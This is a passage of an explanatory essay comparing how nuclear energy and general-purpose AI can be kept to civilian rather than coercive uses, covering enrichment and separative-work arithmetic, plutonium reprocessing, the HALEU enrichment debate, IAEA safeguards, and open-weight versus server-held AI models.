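# Separating civilian from coercive uses: nuclear power compared with general-purpose AI

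## What has to be separated: reactors from bombs, and the uses of one AI model

Nuclear energy and artificial intelligence are dual-use technologies. Both have many peaceful uses, and both can help one party attack or control another. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to keep the peaceful uses of nuclear energy separate from the bomb, with considerable but incomplete success. A newer question is whether they can do the same with general-purpose AI, in which one model performs many different tasks.

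A country can run nuclear reactors for decades without having a bomb. In January 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects civilian nuclear programmes, listed 415 working power reactors in 31 countries (*In Operation & Suspended Operation*). Only seven of those countries are among the nine nuclear-armed states listed in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The other 24, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and Spain, have no nuclear weapons. The remaining two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have no power reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, an industry publication, gives the mean age of the world's working reactors as 33 years in August 2026, and 46 of them started up more than 50 years ago.

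A company that has trained a strong AI model, by contrast, holds a single very large file of numbers. The same file can help a doctor interpret symptoms, find a way into a bank's computers or sort a population's messages for signs of dissent. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) gives a small example. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users had generated comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy, edited work reports, and sought help designing systems to monitor social media. They used the same product for office work and surveillance design, changing only their instructions. This evidence is limited, because OpenAI noted in a separate account of similar users that they typically wanted help designing or promoting such tools and did not ask ChatGPT to carry out the monitoring.

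### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a free neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two large fragments and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). If at least one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A power reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to make steam, which turns a turbine. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies through the material in a fraction of a second. Both devices need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction.

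Uranium in the ground is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The first route to a bomb is therefore enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. The most common type of power reactor runs on fuel with up to about 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classifies enriched uranium as low-enriched below 20 percent uranium-235 and highly enriched at or above 20 percent.

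Plutonium, the second route, occurs in nature only in traces. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction as uranium-235 does. Essentially every reactor makes plutonium this way, according to *Fissile Material Basics*, a primer from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER). But the plutonium sits in the used fuel among highly radioactive waste, and nobody can put it in a weapon until a reprocessing plant has separated it chemically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) rates this step easier than enrichment, because it separates different elements rather than isotopes of one element, but Holdren considers the technology more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide. Radiation partly explains the difference, since the chemistry is well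 established but workers have to carry it out by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Both routes branch off from the chain of plants used to make electricity, which the IAEA's *The nuclear fuel cycle* (2011) describes from start to finish. Miners extract the ore, and a mill crushes it and turns it into uranium oxide, a yellow powder. A conversion plant turns the powder into a gas for enrichment. A fuel factory then turns the enriched gas back into a solid, bakes it into ceramic pellets and packs these into metal tubes. The fuel spends three to six years in a reactor. It then cools under water for some years, and the operator stores it, buries it or sends it for reprocessing. The spent fuel is roughly 96 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 3 percent waste.

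Of these steps, only enrichment and reprocessing can supply material ready for a weapon. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a shortage of weapon-usable material is the main obstacle for anyone who wants to build a bomb. A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad can generate electricity without owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

### Training a model, using it and holding it

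The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers make an AI model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the weights with selected examples and with rewards and penalties for good and bad answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of weights, and whoever holds them can copy, run and alter the model.

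To use the model, a person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and a computer runs the instruction through the weights to produce an answer. Developers call the model an agent if they connect it to tools, such as a web browser, that let it take actions on a computer. Because the user's instruction sets the task, people can use the same model to draft a contract or to write malicious software.

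The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), distinguishes general-purpose systems from task-specific ones, which are built for a particular job. Its example of general-purpose use is healthcare, where staff use the systems for paperwork and patients consult the same systems about their symptoms. The panel notes that the stakes of these uses differ even though the technology is identical.

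A model may have abilities its developer did not aim for. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, did not train its Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model became skilled at them through training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

A company can give people access to an AI model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and have customers send requests over the internet, which lets it set terms, watch for abuse, block requests and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

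*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see them. The developer can never withdraw the release. But the framework adds that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that their misuse is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, a description that fits states. It also says that even a company that serves a model from its own machines has only a narrow view of what its customers eventually do with the answers.

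Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Server access restrains customers but not the company, which holds the weights and can give itself or a favoured client different terms. Anthropic's system card of June 2026, a document on the testing of its models, suggests how much such terms can matter. Its Fable 5 model scores about as well as its Mythos 5 model except in areas where Fable's safety classifiers, programs that detect risky requests, apply. Outsiders who use Fable 5 are subject to those limits, but Anthropic holds the weights of both models.

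### Civilian use, coercive use and separability

Civilian use here means use for ordinary economic, scientific or personal ends. Coercive use means use to force, threaten, attack, surveil or repress people or states.

This line differs from the one between civilians and soldiers. An army's use of AI to run its payroll is civilian, and a police ministry's use of AI to track dissidents is coercive. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, follow a third line, which separates the bomb from other uses, including some coercive ones. Under the most common type of safeguards agreement, a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose such as a submarine's reactor, as long as it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and does not use the material for explosives.

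AI has no single counterpart to the bomb. Its coercive uses include breaking into computer networks, mass surveillance, propaganda and planning attacks, and several of these closely resemble civilian uses. A security team that probes its employer's network for weaknesses does much the same technical work as an intruder. The difference is that the network's owner has consented, but the request the model receives may not mention this.

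Separability is how far a society can allow a technology's civilian uses while preventing its coercive ones. A policy can fall short by blocking civilian uses or by failing to prevent coercive ones. Closing every country's reactors and fuel plants would remove the civilian route to a bomb, but it would not separate the two uses because it would also end nuclear electricity. Similarly, an AI filter that refuses every question about computer security hinders defenders as well as some attackers.

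### Where a separation can lie

Civilian and coercive uses can be separated by the material or artefact itself, when what people need for civilian purposes may be unfit for coercive ones without much further work. The standard example is low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA classes as "indirect use" material because a state would have to process it further before it could make an explosive.

The idea of basing nuclear control on a material goes back to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 study for the US State Department. The report argued that uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can maintain a chain reaction, so a control system could concentrate on uranium and include thorium as a precaution. It acknowledged that control would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron. Task-specific AI systems allow the same kind of separation,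 since a program that can only look for tumours in X-ray images is no use to a hacker.

Civilian and coercive uses can also be separated by having another institution hold the dangerous part. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it away after use, as Holdren notes, so that reactor needs no Iranian enrichment plant. An AI company that keeps a model's weights and sells only its answers plays a similar role. Such arrangements do not limit the holder, and they limit the customer only as long as the holder is willing and able to keep control.

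The remaining way to separate civilian from coercive uses is through rules on conduct, which let the same people keep the same technology but forbid some uses of it. Such rules apply to a state that enriches uranium and has promised not to make nuclear explosives, and to a customer who accepts an AI company's terms of use. The German research institute bidt, in *The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, holds that an outright ban on a dual-use technology is generally neither possible nor desirable. Arms control then has to define which uses are legitimate. These rules depend on someone who can detect a breach and respond to it.

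In practice the three support one another, and a rule is easier to enforce when inspectors can detect a breach from the material itself. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium at a plant that declared only reactor fuel has learned something important without knowing anyone's intentions, whereas finding a copy of a general-purpose model in a data centre reveals little about what its owner does with it. Arms control theorists use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one.

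### Why separability bears on power

If a technology's civilian uses can be separated well from its coercive ones, outsiders can give a state or firm the civilian benefits without the means to coerce others. The 24 countries that have reactors but no bombs are in roughly this position. If the uses cannot be separated, economic and coercive capability grow together. A firm that builds a better model to sell to hospitals and banks also gains a better tool for surveillance and attack, as does any government that can command the firm.

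With AI, a small number of actors would hold these capabilities. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. It warns that such concentration could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

Wider distribution of AI is the obvious remedy for concentrated power, and Tse and colleagues count the diffusion of power among the main benefits of open weights. But if civilian and coercive uses cannot be separated, distributing the benefits also spreads the means of coercion, and withholding those means leaves both in the hands of a few. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes both risks. Some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the weights, while others might concentrate a great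 deal of power if developers keep them closed. How far can anyone allow the civilian uses of general-purpose AI while preventing the coercive ones? If not very far, what else could limit the power that comes from AI?

Civilian and coercive uses can be partly separated in both nuclear energy and AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* points out that the same enrichment materials, equipment and expertise serve power stations and weapons, and the operator of a commercial enrichment plant can reconfigure it to make bomb material. Uranium enriched to the level of reactor fuel has already been through most of the enrichment work that a weapon requires. Because physics alone does not keep civilian and military uses apart, states have had to add institutions and rules. Some civilian uses of AI can also be separated from coercive ones. A hospital that buys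 a task-specific system for reading scans, or a law firm that rents a filtered model by the month, gains very little that would help it coerce anyone.

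## The physical difference between reactor fuel and bomb material

In early 1946, a board of consultants to the US State Department tried to work out which nuclear activities a country could safely run for itself. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that developed the atomic bomb. The State Department published the result, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, on 28 March.

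The consultants first argued that atomic energy's dependence on uranium limited the scope of the problem. Rich deposits seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, and uranium had few other commercial uses at the time, so a control authority would have a limited area to survey. The consultants wanted a scheme with a good chance of lasting a decade or two. They thought that if another material later became usable, adding it to a working system would be easier than setting up the system had been.

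### Safe activities, dangerous activities and denaturing

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity safe if it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intended and even with little supervision. It called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and building the weapon. This test covered what a plant could do after minor changes as well as what it already did. The report therefore classed uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives as dangerous, and proposed that an international authority run them. Under this proposal, nations and companies could freely use radioactive tracers in medicine and operate small research reactors.

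Power reactors were harder to classify as safe or dangerous. The consultants hoped to make many of them safe by "denaturing" their fuel, or mixing the fissile material with something that made it unsuitable for explosives but left it usable in a reactor. To make weapons from such fuel, a country that seized it would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build weapons plants. The consultants thought this might take two or three years. But denatured fuel had to come from dangerous plants, and dangerous reactors would generate about as much power as safe ones, so roughly half of atomic power would remain an international monopoly. The consultants also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that the authority would have to keep re-examining it.

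The technical facts about denaturing were secret, and the public soon misunderstood how much safety it offered. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, convened a group of its scientists, and the State Department released their clarification on 9 April. The twelve signatories included Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. They explained that a denaturant is an isotope with the same chemical properties as the explosive material, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove it. To remove it, a country would need an isotope separation plant like the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building the plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plant already existed. The scientists concluded that other countries should not rely on denaturing for even one year's delay unless they had reasonable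 assurance that no such plant existed.

Today's reactor fuel is effectively denatured uranium, since it is a little uranium-235 diluted with a great deal of uranium-238. How much protection this gives depends on how long a country would need to remove the uranium-238.

### Measuring the work of enrichment

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and divides it into an enriched stream, the product, and a depleted stream, the tails. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for students of nuclear economics, gives two balance equations for these streams. With slightly simplified symbols they are:

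F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

F, P and T are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, in kilograms. The small letters f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, so that p = 0.9 means 90 percent. The top equation holds because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, and the bottom one because the same is true of uranium-235. Together they give the amount of feed that a plant needs:

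F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, usually between 0.2 and 0.4 percent, according to Holdren. Leaving more saves enrichment work but uses more uranium.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), using this formula:

S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

In the value function V, x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a stream, 1 − x is the fraction of uranium-238, and ln is the natural logarithm. V measures how thoroughly the two isotopes are sorted. It is zero for an equal mixture and rises as the material approaches purity in either isotope. Tails have a high value because they are almost pure uranium-238. The separative work, S, is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in.

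Barzashka and Oelrich recount in *Separation Theory* that the physicist Paul Dirac first treated this problem in 1941. The value function has its odd form so that a machine's separative work does not depend on the concentration of the gas that enters it. A centrifuge rated at 50 SWU a year therefore has the same capacity whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material. According to the MIT handout, separative work is also proportional to the energy and capital required for many enrichment technologies, which makes it a fair measure of cost.

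Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The feed it needs is

F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg

so the tails come to 217.25 kg. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is then

S = 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

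If the plant starts from reactor fuel at 4.5 percent, the same formulas give 21.4 kg of feed and about 60 SWU. The other 133 SWU, 69 percent of the total, went into making the fuel. Holdren finds a similar share, 71 percent, for fuel at 5 percent and a product at 93 percent.

Most of the enrichment work comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium. Going from natural uranium to 4.5 percent means removing about 197 kg of tails for each kilogram of eventual bomb material. Between 4.5 and 20 percent the plant removes another 17 kg, and between 60 and 90 percent only half a kilogram. Reaching 20 percent takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, even though 20 is less than a quarter of 90.

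The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The table applies the formulas to that amount, assuming 0.3 percent tails throughout, and converts the remaining work into days for a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year.

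| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of work already done | SWU left for one significant quantity | Days at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711 percent) | 218 kg | none | 5,360 | 391 |
| 4.5 percent | 21.4 kg | 69 percent | 1,660 | 121 |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 90 percent | 510 | 37 |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 98 percent | 126 | 9 |

The figures in days assume an ideal plant that runs at full capacity, loses nothing and needs no time for rearrangement, and they exclude the work a country would have to do after enrichment. The ratios between the rows are more reliable. With the same machines, a country that starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent, the level Iran had reached before the strikes of June 2025, finishes more than 40 times faster than one that starts with natural uranium.

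### Why the line runs through the plant

Fueling a large power reactor for a year takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. Barzashka and Oelrich estimate that one large reactor running on 3.3 percent fuel needs about 109,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, and Holdren puts the figure at 146,000 SWU for 5 percent fuel. A plant with a capacity of 125,000 SWU a year could produce about 23 significant quantities in a year if its operator switched from fuel to bomb material, even starting from natural uranium. Plants sized to the two published estimates could produce 20 and 27. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that the smaller plant could make enough for 52 bombs in a year if it started from fuel-grade uranium and had enough of it in stock.

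An enrichment plant far too small to be a sensible source of reactor fuel can still be large enough to matter for weapons. The 5,000 SWU plant in the table could make about 800 kg of 4.5 percent fuel a year, around 4 percent of what a large reactor uses, but it could produce a significant quantity from natural uranium in 13 months. At the 50 SWU a year that Holdren gives for a modern commercial centrifuge, it would need only about 100 machines, compared with roughly 2,900 for the plant that serves one reactor in his example.

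Uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, as Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Science*, and only a few countries can enrich it further. A country that buys this fuel but has no enrichment plant cannot turn it into bomb material, even though 69 percent of the enrichment work is already done. A country with a plant could make bomb material without starting from reactor fuel, but it would need more time. Separating civilian from coercive uses therefore depends on who has enrichment plants and how long they would need to make bomb material.

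New equipment can move the line between reactor fuel and bomb material. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed what NRC (2026) describes as the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, to be built in Kentucky to recover uranium from old stockpiles. A given product requires the same separative work whatever the technology, but the technology affects a plant's size, cost and visibility.

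### Plutonium in used fuel

An ordinary power reactor produces large amounts of plutonium. The large reactor Holdren describes takes in about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Its spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so it discharges about 200 kg of plutonium a year. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so this is about 25 significant quantities a year, close to the number that the reactor's enrichment plant could produce as highly enriched uranium.

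Radiation from fission products, the fragments of split atoms, protects this plutonium. Pochon (2026), who spent his career at the French Atomic Energy Commission, notes in *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* that a reprocessing plant needs a very high level of protection even after the fuel has cooled for several years. Pochon also notes that the shorter-lived fission products decay over a few centuries. The radiation barrier is therefore strong when the fuel leaves the reactor and weakens with age, while most of the plutonium remains.

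Reprocessing deliberately removes the barrier. Civilian plants use a chemical process called PUREX (plutonium uranium extraction) to separate the uranium and plutonium from the radioactive waste. Engineers originally developed it to obtain plutonium for weapons, and most countries that mastered reprocessing first did so for that purpose. Pochon writes that Japan is the only country now using PUREX that has no nuclear weapons. Japan began building its Rokkasho plant in 1993, and after repeated delays the plant was due to start in 2026. Japan applies very strict monitoring under IAEA safeguards.

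The civilian case for reprocessing is that used fuel still holds most of the energy of the original uranium. France reprocesses its fuel systematically and puts the plutonium back into its reactors as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. But fresh uranium has stayed cheap, and few of the fast reactors that were supposed to burn most of the plutonium have been built, so large stocks have accumulated. Pochon puts separated civilian plutonium at 90 to 100 tonnes in France and about 140 tonnes in the United Kingdom. The British stock is about 17,500 significant quantities of 8 kg each. In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise its plutonium and eventually bury it.

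Engineers have proposed variants of reprocessing that never produce pure plutonium. The French COEX process extracts uranium and plutonium together, and other processes keep some radioactive elements mixed with the plutonium. Pochon thinks these changes may help against theft by terrorist groups. They offer less protection against a government that owns the plant, because uranium and plutonium are different elements and chemists can separate them. The 1946 scientists had wanted a denaturant that chemists could not remove.

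The consultants of 1946 hoped to denature plutonium as well as uranium. Fuel that spends years in a power reactor accumulates heavier plutonium isotopes, which make this "reactor-grade" plutonium less attractive to weapon designers than plutonium from lightly used fuel. But in a 1997 assessment that Kemp and colleagues quote, the US Department of Energy concluded that a state or group with no more than first-generation weapons technology could make a weapon from it. Plutonium from power reactors therefore has no widely accepted equivalent of low-enriched uranium, which a country can hold in bulk without being able to use it directly in a bomb. Once a plant has separated the plutonium, guarding and inspection are the main barriers to its use in a weapon.

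The US government withdrew its support for commercial reprocessing in 1976, citing the risk of proliferation and doubts about the economics. Interest has revived alongside plans for more reactors. Gwiazdowski (2025), in *Nuclear Recycling Is Not a Panacea*, argues that the new push ignores lessons from earlier attempts. Pochon is more sympathetic, but he wants governments to settle the security and economic questions first because a badly managed revival could set back nuclear energy as a whole.

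### How 20 percent became the dividing line

In 1954 the United States was preparing to export research reactors under its Atoms for Peace programme. Higher enrichment allows a more compact reactor that yields more neutrons for research, so the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to export fuel as highly enriched as it could without spreading the bomb. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, quotes the advice of Lawrence Hafstad, an official of the commission. Based on information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Hafstad reported that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. He recommended against exporting fuel above 20 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, he considered the material harmless only if the amount sent to any one country stayed below a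 limit, which fell from 100 kg at 10 percent to about 31 kg at 20 percent.

Hafstad's line thus depended on quantity as well as concentration. The US government later dropped the limit on quantity, and the IAEA began classifying all uranium enriched below 20 percent as indirect-use material. Kemp and colleagues trace a similar change in American security rules, which exempted uranium below 20 percent, in any quantity, from the controls on weapon-usable uranium. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that officials saw little danger because only research reactors used such fuel, and in small amounts. Officials also expected future power stations to run on plutonium, which is far more attractive for making bombs.

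For part of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ignored the 20 percent enrichment limit. They used research reactors to win allies and, according to IPFM, exported ones fuelled with weapon-grade uranium to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. Exporters revived the limit for new reactors after India's first nuclear test in 1974. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington and Moscow began converting the older reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

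Uranium enriched to 5 percent has already undergone 71 percent of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material. That share rises smoothly to 83 percent at 10 percent enrichment and 90 percent at 20 percent, with no abrupt change at the 20 percent threshold. A fixed threshold is still practical because inspectors can measure enrichment and governments can agree on a number. It also gives reactor designers a reason to choose fuel enriched to just below the limit.

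### The dispute over HALEU

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, although some specialists start the range at 10 percent. It allows smaller reactor cores and longer intervals between refuelling. More than half of the small modular reactors in development will need it, and only Russia and China can currently produce it at scale, according to the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*. Many designers choose a level near the top of the range. TerraPower's Natrium demonstration reactor would use fuel enriched to an average of 18.5 percent, and Oklo's Aurora would use 19.75 percent, according to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*.

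In *Science* in June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues challenged the 20 percent line, arguing that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon if there were enough of it. Research reactors had never held enough, but many of the new power reactors would contain hundreds or thousands of kilograms. If HALEU became an ordinary fuel without new restrictions, they wrote, countries could lawfully produce and process weapon-usable material, "eliminating the sharp distinction between peaceful and nonpeaceful nuclear programs". They called for a new study by the US weapons laboratories, with independent review, and suggested a limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactor fuel. If reactors kept using more highly enriched fuel, they wanted large quantities moved from security Category II, which aims to detect theft early, to Category I, which requires operators to prevent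 it.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in September that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It credited IAEA inspections and material accounting, and stressed that a working explosive is hard to make from HALEU and, in its view, impossible to make from some types of fuel. It objected most to the United States changing the threshold on its own. Both sides claimed support from a 2023 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

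In January 2025, Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel replied in *Science* that the existing standards dated from when only research reactors used HALEU, in small quantities. This is a good reply to the American Nuclear Society's historical evidence, because a clean record with kilograms in research reactors is weak evidence about trade in tonnes. The 12 percent figure is less certain, because Kemp and colleagues derived it from open sources and a simplified formula, and outsiders cannot check it against the classified studies. But Kemp and colleagues could cite 1984 congressional testimony by J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons.

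Even if HALEU is useless in a bomb without further enrichment, a country with an enrichment plant would be much closer to bomb material holding HALEU than holding ordinary fuel. This conclusion does not depend on classified work. With the tails again at 0.3 percent, one significant quantity takes about 1,540 SWU from 5 percent uranium, 920 from 10 percent and 510 from 20 percent. The plant of 5,000 SWU a year would need 113, 67 and 37 days, respectively. Moving from ordinary fuel to the top of the HALEU range therefore cuts the remaining work by two-thirds. These savings make no difference to a country without an enrichment plant, for which what matters is whether HALEU can be used directly in a bomb.

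The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread, accepted that the matter needed study. Its administrator, Hruby (2025), announced in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. She noted that the risk depends on the type of reactor and the fuel's form and quantity, as well as its enrichment. Later that year, Lyman (2025) again argued in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* that policymakers had not adequately considered the risks of moving to HALEU.

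Government support for the fuel grew in the meantime. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion in enrichment contracts, including $1.8 billion to General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating to produce HALEU, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports. In September General Matter applied for a licence to build a $1.5 billion enrichment plant in Kentucky. It intends to ask for permission to make HALEU in 2027 and has begun preparing the site for it. Future demand remains uncertain because many of the reactors that would use the fuel exist only as designs.

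Until new plants open, some HALEU comes from highly enriched uranium that the military no longer needs, which the NNSA dilutes and provides to industry, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). This is denaturing much as the 1946 consultants imagined it, although the product can be far more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. Some government allocations also serve the military. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that the July 2026 round included fuel for a small reactor for the US Air Force and for a NASA mission to Mars.

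Fuel for ordinary power stations has also begun to exceed 5 percent enrichment. In September 2025 the American regulator allowed Urenco's plant in New Mexico to enrich uranium up to 10 percent, and *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company announced its first cylinder of the more highly enriched uranium in November 2026. *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the fuel maker had signed a contract in September for the first full reload above 5 percent at an operating American reactor. These enrichment levels are still below the 10 to 12 percent limit that Kemp and colleagues proposed, but they mean that more of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done in commercial fuel.

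Governments have sometimes added a legal boundary where the physical difference between the two uses is small. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, American law and policy restrict national security uses of imported uranium and of uranium enriched with foreign technology. Such uranium can fuel a power station but is off limits for weapons, even though its atoms are no different. China is completing three large centrifuge plants that, according to the Arms Control Association, have implications for both its growing fleet of power reactors and its weapons programme. Analysts found the plants in satellite images, which can show a building and its rough size but not the enrichment level of the uranium inside.

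## How inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian

To find out what uranium a plant holds, outsiders have to go inside and measure it. IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

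### The treaty's bargain

The inspectors' authority comes mainly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary (IAEA, 2022) summarises its terms. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are the members that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Article I forbids these five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states get them. Article II commits all other members not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

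Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also bars every member from supplying them with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material is subject to safeguards. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy peacefully and commits them to exchange equipment and knowledge. These terms were one reason states accepted inspection. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

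Unlike the 1946 plan, the NPT leaves enrichment plants under national control. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, provided they declare the work, admit inspectors and make no explosives. A state can therefore lawfully own plants that could make material for a bomb, and other states rely on inspectors to detect misuse.

Each state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control, whether or not the state has declared it. Inspectors check that none of this material goes into explosives, although a state can arrange to withdraw some for uses such as submarine fuel. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so they do not apply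 to mines and ore mills.

For two decades inspectors concentrated on the plants that states had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Checks on Iraq's declared material had not revealed the programme. The IAEA now distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness, because a declaration can be accurate about everything it lists and still omit an entire plant.

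In 1992 the IAEA's board began requiring states to provide design information for a new plant as soon as the government decides to build it, rather than only 180 days before nuclear material arrives there. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their agreements. States that adopt it must also report on their uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialised equipment, reactor-grade graphite and heavy water. They must also give inspectors access to more locations, including some that hold no nuclear material.

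### From declaration to conclusion

An inspection cycle starts when the state sends the IAEA the plant's design. Inspectors visit to confirm that the operator has built the plant as described. They then divide the plant into material balance areas, zones small and simple enough for the operator to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator records each batch, and the state's nuclear authority passes the accounts to the IAEA.

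At intervals, often once a year, the operator stops to take stock and closes the balance for each area:

M = (B + I − O) − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out, and E is the stock the operator finds at the end. M is the "material unaccounted for". Suppose an area began with 500 kg of uranium, received 2,000 kg and shipped 1,900 kg. It should hold 600 kg, so if the operator finds 597 kg, M is 3 kg.

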